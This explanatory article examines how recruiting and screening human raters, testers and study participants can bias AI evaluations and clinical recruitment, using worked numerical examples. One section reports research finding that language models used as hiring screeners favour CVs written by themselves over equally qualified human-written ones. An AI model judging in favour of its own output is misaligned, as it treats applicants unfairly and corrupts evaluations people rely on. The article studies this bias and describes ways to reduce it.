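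None of this shows what caused the disparities or the repeated rejections, and Bana says in an interview by Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the paper contains no causal evidence. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and adds that the employees used to train the models may not be very diverse. The study also covers games, not language models, and the researchers don't know what employers did with the recommendations.

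### One screener for several AI developers

Repeated rejection matters for AI evaluation because several competing developers may draw their raters from the same marketplace. Mercor reuses assessments much as pymetrics reuses game results. Steps an applicant has completed carry over to later applications, and Mercor allows up to three retakes of an interview, counted across all applications. One poor interview could therefore keep someone out of projects for several labs.

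Suppose five developers each need raters, and screening rejects 40% of applicants. If the developers used five independent screeners, about 1% of applicants would be rejected by all five (0.4⁵), compared with 40% if every developer relied on a single decision by one marketplace. In practice the figure would fall between the two, since projects have different requirements.

Sharing a screener also makes its errors harder to notice. In a pool of 1,000 potential raters, for example, 700 might be in group A and 300 in group B. If 90% of group A and 50% of group B find a chatbot's answers acceptable, the true acceptance rate is 78%.

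| Screener | Passes from A | Passes from B | Raters who find the answers acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 60% | 30% | 83% |
| Favours B | 30% | 60% | 72% |
| Treats both alike | 50% | 50% | 78% |

Five developers with different screeners might get results between 72% and 83%, and the disagreement would prompt someone to ask why. If all five used the first screener, they would all get about 83%, which would look like strong confirmation even though every result contained the same error. This is an inference from the arithmetic and the hiring data, and no one has measured it among raters.

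Companies that share a screener don't always reject the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if companies use one ranking and each hires the best candidate still available, someone rejected by the first company may be hired by a later one, because candidates move up as those above them take jobs. How far this helps raters depends on their contracts. In its advertisement, Mercor tells interviewers to confirm each expert's "exclusivity", and if experts can serve only one client, the next client has to look further down the list. But if the same high scorers can work for every lab, or if the marketplace uses a fixed pass mark, lower-ranked candidates don't move up.

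### Who completes an AI interview

Software can reject applicants based on their interviews only if they turn up for them. Aka and colleagues ran two experiments on micro1's platform, and two of the researchers work at the company. Together, the experiments show why an employer might like AI interviews and why a researcher who needs a representative sample should worry about them.

In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs and 1,108 completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned these applicants to recruiters who saw the interview report or to recruiters who saw only the CV and a score based on it. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which group of recruiters had chosen them. Of the applicants chosen with the report, 46% passed this interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

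The second experiment covered 34,493 applicants for a junior software job. About 25,500 were invited to the AI interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes, and only 25% completed it. The other 19,133 stayed on the recruiters' list, but in practice the recruiters didn't consider them, so an unfinished interview counted as a rejection although nobody had set that rule. This is a documented case of missing data in the kind of process that supplies AI raters.

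Women and people with more experience were slightly more likely to drop out. But measured characteristics, including education and the CV score, explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, so matching the sample on them would not correct for other differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed. Of the people who completed the interview and failed, 21% reported a new job five months later, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. The researchers infer from this that completion partly reflects how hard someone is looking for work. That may be useful information for a software company, but a panel of raters who are keen jobseekers could differ from a chatbot's ordinary users in many ways, including how much time they have and how they feel about AI.

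The experiment doesn't show that the AI put people off, because the comparison group had no interview. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by randomly assigning 3,296 applicants for American technology jobs to a recorded interview with no interviewer present, a live online interview, or no interview. The recorded interview cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, and the live one cut it by 17, though the live figure is less certain because only 94 people were in that group. The recorded interview put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it.

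When professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool assessed the same interviews, the AI's shortlists had a higher share of women than the recruiters' (by over 10 percentage points) and of people from under-represented racial groups (by over 7 points). A developer who replaced human assessors with this kind of tool could therefore get a more diverse shortlist but still lose women at the previous step because of the format. Checking only the scores would not reveal that loss.

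Telling people that AI is involved can also lower participation. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers said AI would do the matching than when they said a human would or didn't specify.

### When applicants can choose the interviewer

A much larger experiment found little resistance to AI interviewers. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines and randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that 67,056 of the 70,884 applications were eligible for random assignment, and that the main comparison between AI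 and human interviewers covers 53,660.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% got a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12%. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to start and stay at least a month. About 60% of the company's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

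Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Those who did had lower average scores on language and analytical tests than those who picked a human. In the group assigned to the AI, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical problems affected 7%.

These results needn't conflict with the heavy losses in the other experiments. The Philippine applicants wanted entry-level jobs and had already passed a first screening. The AI also held a conversation with them, whereas Avery and colleagues' applicants recorded answers with nobody responding. A marketplace can't assume that doctors or lawyers would react like either group.

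Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises work by Jabarian and Reshidi, who used the experiment's data to model how applicants and companies would behave if employers used the choice itself as information. The experiment did not observe this behaviour directly.

| In the model | Companies | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Companies ignore the choice | Lose | Gain overall, with more hires of both strong and weak matches |
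| Companies use the choice, and applicants don't know | Gain | High-ability applicants gain, low-ability ones lose |
| Both sides know that the choice counts | Gain slightly | High-ability applicants gain slightly, low-ability ones lose |

In the last case, low-ability applicants do worse than they would if the company assigned interviewers at random. In the simulations, the overall result was best when companies combined human and AI screening.

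The observed result is enough to justify caution when screening raters. If people with weaker language skills prefer the AI, a marketplace that treats this preference as a bad sign would remove some of them before anyone assessed their work. That might be sensible for a project that needs legal drafting, but it would be harmful if the developer wanted to know whether people who struggle with English can understand a chatbot's answers.

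### When language models prefer their own writing

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their CVs, and employers use them to read those CVs. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a screening model favours its own prose. They had several language models produce their own versions of 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common. Then they asked the models to choose between versions, controlling for content quality.

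Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, and the larger ones, such as GPT-4o, were among the most biased. When comparing CVs written by different models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over those from Llama 3.3 and, to a smaller degree, GPT-4o, but Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o showed no consistent preference.

The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who had used the screener's model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in areas such as agriculture and the arts. It was also among the largest in finance, a field from which AI labs recruit experts.

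Suppose half of a marketplace's equally qualified applicants use the screener's model for their CVs and half write their own. An advantage of 23% would raise the first group's share of the shortlist from 50% to 55%, and an advantage of 60% would raise it to 62%. The pool would contain too many people who already use AI, especially users of one company's product. If these people also like that model's style more than others do, its answers will get higher ratings than they would from a fair sample. The risk is greatest when a developer uses its own model to choose the people who will compare it with its rivals. Xu and colleagues studied hiring, so the effect on ratings is an inference, and their figures don't measure its size.

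Two simple changes reduced the screening models' preference for their own text over human writing by 17% to 63%, depending on the model. The researchers either told the model to ignore where a CV came from and judge only its content, or had it vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. All the models they tested date from around 2024, so a marketplace would need to repeat the test on the model it uses now.

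A marketplace can also rely less on CVs by checking what people can do. In Aka and colleagues' second experiment, 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill on their CV that the AI then rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer reviewed 60 of the transcripts and agreed with the AI in 96% of cases on whether the applicant had shown a given skill. An interview like this gives people with plainly written CVs a chance to show their skills, but three-quarters of those invited in the experiment never completed it.

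## How the choice of raters and testers changes an AI evaluation

When screening excludes some would-be raters, the result of an evaluation may change a lot or hardly at all, depending mainly on whether those people would have given different answers. If a developer asks raters to check arithmetic, a more skilled pool is better because the goal is to find out what is true. But if the question is whether an answer is offensive, the pool has to resemble the target population, because the developer wants to know what people think.

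### Where a skewed pool matters

Many developers require would-be raters to pass a qualification test, a set of questions with fixed answers, before they get work. Suppose a target population has 800 people in group A and 200 in group B, and 90% of group A but only 50% of group B pass the test, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The pool then has 720 people from A and 100 from B, so B's share falls from 20% to about 12%.

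| Share of raters who | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Qualified pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an arithmetic error | 95% | 93% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Prefer a new model to a much weaker one | 87% | 77% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| Prefer a new model to a close rival | 52% | 40% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Flag a certain answer as harmful | 10% | 40% | 16.0% | 13.7% |

The skew hardly matters in the first two rows. In the third, it moves the result by one point, which changes the winner. In the last row, the pool understates by about a seventh the share of people who find the answer harmful.

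Reweighting by group would correct every row, because in this example the people who passed think like the people in their group who failed. This is often not true of real tests, where candidates pass by agreeing with whoever wrote the answers.

### Screening by agreement

Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020), in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, wanted to score traits such as confidence in a way that people of all backgrounds would accept. They recruited raters of several ethnicities, had each one score 50 interview videos, and removed those whose scores differed too much from the others'. The remaining 31 rated the full set. The researchers then removed the raters who disagreed with the rest on average, and called the mean of the remaining scores a consensus. A view held by only a few raters was very unlikely to remain after both rounds, so the final agreement is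 weak evidence that people in general agree.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors, called labellers, to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. When choosing them, OpenAI measured how closely candidates agreed with its own researchers. It used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers labellers would prefer, and then trained InstructGPT to score well on those predictions. The labellers' tastes therefore shaped the model as well as its evaluation.

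Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared these labels with their own. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively, using soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

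The researchers had good reason to test candidates, since they wanted labellers who would notice content that could upset different groups, and for legal reasons they couldn't select contractors by demographic traits. But a candidate who took offence where the researchers didn't would lose marks just as a careless one would. A bar of 75% is also higher than it sounds, because researchers on an earlier text summarisation project had agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

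Testing labellers before hiring them seems to have made little difference to InstructGPT's main result. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the tested group, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the tested group.

That is reassuring, but as in the second row of the table, one option won by a wide margin. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and a lead that large can persist even when the choice of labellers is heavily skewed. The two groups also shared any skew in the suppliers' workforces. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers did not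 represent everyone who would use the models. To save money, they usually had only one person label each comparison, which makes disagreement harder to see.

Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) used a training test to screen out annotators with harmful perspectives for *FACET*, a set of 32,000 images built at Meta to check whether vision systems work less well for some people. The annotators labelled traits such as perceived age and skin tone. They had to reach a high accuracy in training, and the researchers explain in a questionnaire published with the dataset that they thought people with a consistent bias probably couldn't do so.

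The researchers' own labels served as the answer key, however, so an annotator who shared their biases would pass. An annotator with a narrow bias might also pass. Someone who mislabels all ten pictures of male nurses in a training set of 100, but gets everything else right, scores 90%. The test also affected who took part. Gustafson and colleagues had aimed for similar numbers of annotators from each of six world regions, but pass rates differed between regions. A strict English requirement, which they relaxed only for labelling skin tone, may be one reason.

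Skin tone was handled more carefully than the other traits. Three annotators labelled each person's skin tone, and the dataset includes all three answers. This preserves disagreement, but only among annotators who had passed the training.

### When the test selects on the opinion itself

In the last row of the earlier table, the test was unrelated to people's opinions. Suppose instead that the test contains borderline questions whose official answer is "harmless". In group B, 30% of the people who would flag the answer now pass, compared with 63.3% of those who wouldn't. In group A, 90% still pass, whatever their opinions.

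| | Would flag | Would not flag | Share who flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, everyone | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Group B, everyone | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Group A, passed | 72 | 648 | 10% |
| Group B, passed | 24 | 76 | 24% |

The pool still has 720 people from A and 100 from B, so an auditor who checks only the size of each group will see no change. But only 96 of the 820 people flag the answer, which is 11.7%, while the true rate is 16%.

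Reweighting restores group B to 20% of the total but can't restore its opinions:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 24% = 12.8%

This recovers only about a quarter of the shortfall, because the analyst is giving more weight to the members of group B who agreed with the answer key. In terms of the earlier formula, selection is still related to the answer within the group. To correct the estimate fully, the developer would need to know how pass rates vary with opinion, which means asking some of the people who failed the real question.

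A test of subjective judgement can in practice select raters by their attitudes. When 109 crowd workers labelled sexist posts on Twitter, their agreement with experts depended significantly on their political leanings and on how sexist their attitudes were. A developer may reasonably want to exclude sexist raters from such a task, but the resulting pool reflects a decision about whose views should count, so the developer shouldn't present the pool's ratings as public opinion.

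### Does a rater's identity change the ratings?

The flagging example assumes a large gap between groups. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) measured such gaps for online comments. The Google researchers recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35 with help from an outside company. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither.

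Candidates had to score at least 75% on 50 screening questions, and saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong. The researchers left out ambiguous questions about the two identity groups, because including them would have meant declaring one side right. This test is sensible because it checks whether people understand the task without asking them to share a contested opinion.

All three pools then rated the same 25,500 news comments. A third were chosen because they mentioned African American people, a third because they mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third because they mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment, giving 382,500 sets of ratings.

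On average, the pools differed little. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's, so if LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, control raters would call about 9.6% toxic. There was no clear difference in toxicity ratings between the control and African American pools. The widest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds of calling a comment a threat were 0.71 times the African American pool's. African American raters were slightly less likely than control raters to call a comment an insult.

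For just over 12% of individual comments, however, the average toxicity rating from each identity pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The differences went in both directions, so they mostly cancel out in the overall figures. Swapping pools would therefore hardly change an estimate of how much of a website is toxic, but it could change which comments a filter removes.

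Identity explains at most part of the 12%, because chance also produces large differences. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the average ratings of two groups of five people from the same pool will differ by at least a point roughly one time in ten. The subject of the comments is better evidence that identity matters. About 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about half of those where the pools agreed exactly. But this could be partly because comments about identity are harder for anyone to judge.

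The study could also have understated the gaps. The outside company picked the highest-scoring candidates, which may have kept the people who disagreed most with the researchers' idea of toxicity out of all three pools. But the raters knew that their identity had determined their pool, which may have made them more alert to that identity.

### Who rates current models

Developers now publish less about their raters than OpenAI did in 2022. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents for six families of models from five companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The documents mostly explain what kind of feedback raters gave, with limited detail on how the companies chose and trained them or how their backgrounds might affect the data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company's raters resemble its users, and have little basis for estimating how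 much the choice of raters changes a current model.

Chalkidis also notes that developers increasingly rely on feedback from AI models that follow written objectives. This shifts influence from individual raters to whoever writes the objectives.

Some evaluations of the newest systems still depend on human judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. This result is good evidence about what METR needs, but it depends partly on who was judging. Staff at an organisation with less experience of designing evaluations might have found some of them helpful.

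### The case for qualification tests

Developers who drop their tests risk letting in people who click at random, lie about their expertise or have software answer for them. The damage can be as large as the damage from a bad test. In the flagging example, suppose a tenth of an otherwise representative pool answers at random and so flags the answer half the time. The pool will report

0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 50% = 19.4%

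which is 3.4 points too high. The biased test gave a result 4.3 points too low. Once more than about one rater in eight answers at random, having no test is worse than having the biased one.

There is some evidence that tests work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, a two-step test screened out poor summary raters before the main job, and the remaining raters agreed closely with each other. Their ratings matched those of experts less well than hoped, however, so agreement did not guarantee accuracy. During training for FACET, many annotators mistakenly included the guitar when drawing a box around a musician, and the quality of the boxes improved greatly after they got feedback. A test can safely target this kind of error because it is not a matter of opinion.

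InstructGPT's untested labellers agreed with each other more than the tested group did. This is evidence that they weren't clicking at random, which would have lowered their agreement. But they were recruited through established suppliers, and people who sign up on an open website may be less careful.

Tests with fixed answers are also becoming less effective at screening out automated respondents. Current language models can pass many of them, so someone who pastes every question into a chatbot might pass while an attentive person with an unusual view fails.

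### Telling carelessness from disagreement

A low test score doesn't show why someone did badly. To find out, a developer can include questions on which attentive people from every group agree, such as whether a reply to a request for a recipe contains one. A pilot in each group can confirm this agreement. Someone who gets several of these questions wrong is probably careless or has misunderstood the task, whatever their opinions.

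Repeating questions also helps distinguish raters with unusual views from those who click at random, because people with an unusual view tend to give the same answer twice. Suppose ten yes-or-no questions are repeated an hour later, and a rater passes by giving the same answer to at least eight. Someone who clicks at random has about a 5% chance of passing, while someone who repeats each answer 90% of the time has a 93% chance. A person who always presses "yes" would pass, so the developer also needs clear questions whose right answer is "no".

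The pattern of a rater's disagreements can also help developers tell carelessness from real disagreement. Careless errors are scattered across easy and hard questions, whereas real disagreement tends to concentrate on certain topics and is often shared by people with a similar background. When a rater's answers are unusual but consistent, the developer can ask for reasons. If the rater points out a slur the researchers didn't recognise, the answer key needs correcting.

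Speed is a poorer guide to how carefully raters work. Some developers set a minimum time for each answer, but workers on Mechanical Turk report that they often do something else until the time is up.

### People hired to find failures

Testers who probe a system for failures don't need to represent its users in proportion. A developer wants somebody to find each serious problem, even if only a few users would encounter it. But a failure that no tester is likely to trigger will stay hidden.

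Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice only when people describe a medicine by its local name, and 2% of the target population would do so during a test. If n testers work independently and each has a chance q of finding the failure, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a system has a flaw that appears only when someone uses a local name for something, and 2% of users use that name, a representative group of 100 testers has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If screening removes three-quarters of the people who use the name, their share falls to about 0.5% and the chance falls to 39%, so the evaluation is more likely than not to miss the flaw. Inviting a few people who know the local name would work better than adding more testers from the same narrow pool, which is expensive.

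### Developers who declined to work without AI

In studies of whether AI is useful, people can refuse to take part because of the benefit the researchers want to measure. METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to update a study of experienced open-source programmers. The original study, which used data from February to June 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer when programmers were allowed to use AI (interval 2% to 39%).

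The second study began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Participants listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and participants recorded how long each one took.

By then, more programmers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Others joined but held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had done this. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

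Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40. The average saving is 30%. If the programmer keeps half of those 40 out of the study, the measured saving will be 22.5%, even though random assignment worked perfectly on the tasks that were submitted.

METR estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning programmers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger and treats its results as only weak evidence of their size. That seems right, since the missing people and tasks are mostly those where participants expected AI to help most. But these expectations can be wrong, as METR's earlier study found programmers' own estimates quite unreliable.

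Other problems made the comparison less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks where they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Losing tasks after random assignment is more serious than a skewed pool, because it can make the two sets of tasks differ. Some participants also worked on something else while AI agents ran, so their recorded times were unreliable.

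METR considered several new designs. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments could persuade more people to accept the conditions. Assigning each person to use AI for all tasks or for none would make participants less tempted to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same task would stop participants from choosing what to submit.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants worked on the same task with AI. They had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

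Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removed the main reason for refusing. But because the pilot compares two models, it can't show how much either helps compared with having no AI. It also covers only one task, so a model that is unusually good at that task would look more useful than it is on others.

### Whose time sets the benchmark

People can also shape an AI evaluation without using or rating the system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, as the time humans take to complete software tasks that the AI solves with 50% probability. People therefore have to do the tasks themselves, and the measure depends on their speed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, used people "with appropriate expertise".

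If the chosen experts take two hours on a task that takes typical professionals four, the task's measured difficulty is two hours instead of four. If the same ratio holds for every task, every model's horizon halves, for example from 40 hours to 20, even though the models' performance hasn't changed.

Both scales are valid, but for different questions. An employer asking whether AI can do the work of average staff needs average staff's times, while a lab asking whether it can stand in for top engineers needs top engineers' times. Readers need to know whose time a horizon uses in order to interpret it.

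In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the human completion times affect METR's time horizons. A consistent error in those times as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a reported horizon of ten hours could mean anything from about four to 23 hours. METR's original analysis also introduced a selection effect among the human testers by averaging only successful attempts, which leaves out people who struggled and gave up. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

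The rate of progress was much less sensitive. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that halves all horizons does not change how quickly they double.

The choice of human testers would affect the measured growth in a model's time horizon if the testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which is plausible because fewer people can do them. Suppose a model's true horizon on a typical professional's scale grows from one hour to eight in a year, doubling every four months. If the times for short tasks came from typical professionals but those for long tasks came from experts who work twice as fast, the measured horizon would grow only from one hour to four, doubling every six months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data. The question matters more as the tasks get longer, and Newsroom America reports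 that METR's latest update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set.

Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes people. He found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. If a model's horizon falls between two and 30 minutes, choosing faster human testers could therefore change the reported figure a lot, even though a change of that size reflects almost no difference in what the model can do.

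## Designing and checking the invitation step

A hospital recruiting patients and a developer recruiting raters can use almost the same procedure to find and reduce these errors, because both turn a large set of records into a list of people to contact. The table assumes they have already chosen a sensible target for any ranking model.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the target population | Nobody can tell who is missing | Some planning, and outside data |
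| Log every record considered | Exclusions leave no trace | Software changes and secure storage |
| Send unknowns to a person | Thin records count as rejections | Staff time for each case |
| Count each group at every step | Totals hide where a group drops out | Demographic data |
| Read a random sample of rejects | Nobody knows the tool's sensitivity | Staff time, mostly spent on ineligible people |
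| Invite a small random share | The model never learns about people it ranks low | A few less productive invitations |
| Control the make-up of the sample | Groups reply at different rates | More invitations |
| Reweight the results | Some skew remains | A less precise estimate |

### Before anyone is passed over

Researchers should write down the make-up of the target population in numbers, using a source outside the hospital, such as a disease registry. If they use the hospital's own records, people without a record will be missing from both these figures and the invitation list. A developer who defines a chatbot's target population from usage data has a similar problem, because people who gave up on the chatbot no longer appear in the data.

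The log should start before the first filter and have a row for every record, including those a database query drops. Five verdicts cover most cases: pass, fail, unknown, not reached and not finished. "Not reached" is for people staff never got round to calling, and "not finished" is for applicants who abandoned an AI interview. Without these two labels, both groups would be mistaken for people who failed.

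Each row also needs the reason for the verdict and the version of the software. Since a language model's stated reason may not be the real one, the site should also keep the exact input so that someone can rerun the case with small changes. Wójcik and colleagues propose a similar standard, under which an inspector could reconstruct any decision that AI influenced. Nobody has yet validated their framework.

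Staff then settle the unknowns. If they can't get through them all, they should work in random order, because starting with the easiest cases would favour people with fuller records. An online panel can message members who left a profile question blank, and a marketplace can offer a call with a human to people who didn't finish the AI interview.

### Counting each group at every step

An analyst with a complete log can count each group before and after every filter. In this invented example, everyone in the target population is eligible.

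| Step | Group A | Group B | B's pass rate relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 700 | 300 | – |
| Has a record | 665 | 270 | 0.95 |
| Flagged by software | 532 | 162 | 0.75 |
| Confirmed by staff | 505 | 154 | 1.00 |
| Invited | 480 | 131 | 0.89 |
| Accepted | 240 | 52 | 0.79 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 0.51, so people in group B are about half as likely as people in group A to end up in the sample. The software accounts for the largest loss, and differences in how the groups respond to invitations account for the next largest. Retraining staff would not narrow the gap, because staff already treat the groups alike.

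Real data are harder to interpret. If the software flags a smaller share of one group, a smaller share of that group may be eligible. The site also has to count separately for each trial or evaluation project, because pooled figures can hide a failure in one of them.

Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend that researchers use only the filters they need and publish the size of each racial and ethnic group before and after filtering. Even a trivial filter can remove many people. Only 45% of patients at Cedars-Sinai had an address or postcode on file, so recruiting by letter would exclude more than half of them, even if the researchers set no explicit filter.

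### Reading a random sample of rejects

To estimate how many eligible people a tool misses, staff can read a random sample of the files it rejected. Suppose the tool finds 300 eligible people and rejects 5,000 others. If staff read 200 of the rejected files and find 6 eligible people (3%), this suggests that the tool missed about 150 in total.

sensitivity = 300 / (300 + 5,000 × 6/200) = 300 / 450 ≈ 67%

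The estimate is rough because it depends on only six people. The table gives 95% intervals for samples of different sizes. The hours are based on 50 minutes per file, the time Callies and colleagues cite for manual review.

| Files read | Eligible people found | Estimated number missed | Estimated sensitivity | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 (3 to 533) | 75% (36% to 99%) | 42 |
| 200 | 6 | 150 (55 to 321) | 67% (48% to 84%) | 167 |
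| 1,000 | 30 | 150 (102 to 213) | 67% (58% to 75%) | 833 |

Reading 200 files is enough to show that the tool misses a substantial number of people, but not enough to tell whether it misses a sixth of eligible people or half. Reading 50 reveals almost nothing about sensitivity, though it may expose a blunder such as a wrong unit. Even if staff found nobody eligible among 200 people the tool rejected, it could have missed about 91 eligible people, giving it a sensitivity of 77%.

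Comparing miss rates between groups takes more files. If 150 of the 200 files came from group A and 50 from group B, and three people in each group were eligible, the miss rates would be 2% and 6%, but chance could easily produce that difference. Sampling equal numbers from each group makes the comparison more precise.

Staff can also read more files from the group of rejects most likely to include eligible people. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 rejects have thin records, and 10% of them are eligible, compared with 1.25% of the rest. Reading 80 thin files and 120 full ones narrows the margin of error by about an eighth compared with a simple random sample of 200. The analyst must then count each thin file as 12.5 people and each full file as about 33.

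Readers should not know whether the software accepted a file, since that could sway them. The site can hide this by mixing in some files that the software accepted. Readers also overlook eligible patients, and these intervals don't account for that.

A developer can run the same kind of check by paying a random sample of people who failed the qualification test to do the real task. If their work is careful but their opinions differ from those of the people who passed, the test is selecting on opinion.

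### Inviting a small random share

Checking the files of rejected people can't show whether they would have accepted an invitation. To test a model that ranks people by willingness, the site has to invite some people regardless of their score.

Sending a few invitations at random reduces enrolment only slightly. In the earlier example, the site sent 100 invitations ranked by predicted acceptance and enrolled 30 people, all from group A. If it sends 90 by rank and 10 at random, it enrols about 29.

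The benefit of random invitations comes slowly. In the earlier retraining example, group B's true acceptance rate is 35%, but the model still estimates 15%. About five of the ten random invitations in each round go to group B, so after ten rounds with new patients, about 50 people in the group have been invited and about 17 have accepted. The 95% interval for the group's acceptance rate is then roughly 21% to 49%, which is good evidence that the model is wrong. Developers should mark these invitations in the log, because only they test the model fairly on everyone.

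In her interview with Smith, Bana similarly suggests that employers regularly let a random subset of applicants past the first stage to see how they do, since the work probably changes faster than the algorithm. A trial, however, should draw at random only from people whom staff have already found eligible. When only 3% of rejects are eligible, inviting rejects at random would waste almost everyone's time.

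### Quotas and stratified invitations

To **stratify** invitations, a site divides eligible people into groups and chooses how many people to invite at random from each. Suppose the site wants 100 participants and the target population is 70% group A, where 30% of invitees accept, and 30% group B, where 15% accept.

| | Invited from A | Invited from B | Enrolled from A | Enrolled from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
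| Same invitation rate for everyone | 275 | 118 | 82 | 18 |
| Separate rates | 233 | 200 | 70 | 30 |

Separate rates require about 40 more invitations, or roughly 10% more. The method fails if the site can't reach 200 eligible people in group B.

A **quota** instead fixes how many people from each group may or must take part. If a site fills its quotas in the order people reply, it will favour those who answer quickly, who may have more free time. Choosing at random among everyone who replies by a deadline avoids this but adds a short wait.

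Quotas on single traits can leave out combinations of those traits. A sample of ten that must be half women and half young could consist of five young men and five older women. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) makes this point about young women on citizens' panels. Setting a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible, as *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains. Six traits with three categories each need 18 single-trait quotas but have 729 combinations, which is more than the number of people in many samples. Researchers therefore have to pick the few combinations most likely to affect the result.

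### Putting composition into the ranking

Instead of setting fixed limits, developers can train a ranking model to value the make-up of the sample as well as its size. Theodorou, Glass and colleagues (2024), in *FRAMM*, did this for choosing trial sites. For each trial, their software ranks the possible sites and picks the top few. During training, it learns to maximise

reward = U + λF

U is enrolment at the chosen sites minus enrolment at the others, divided by the total. F measures how mixed the participants are, using entropy:

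F = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of participants in racial group k. With six groups, F is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and about 1.79 if all the groups are the same size. The number λ sets how much enrolment the trial will give up for a more mixed sample. At λ = 0, the software ignores composition.

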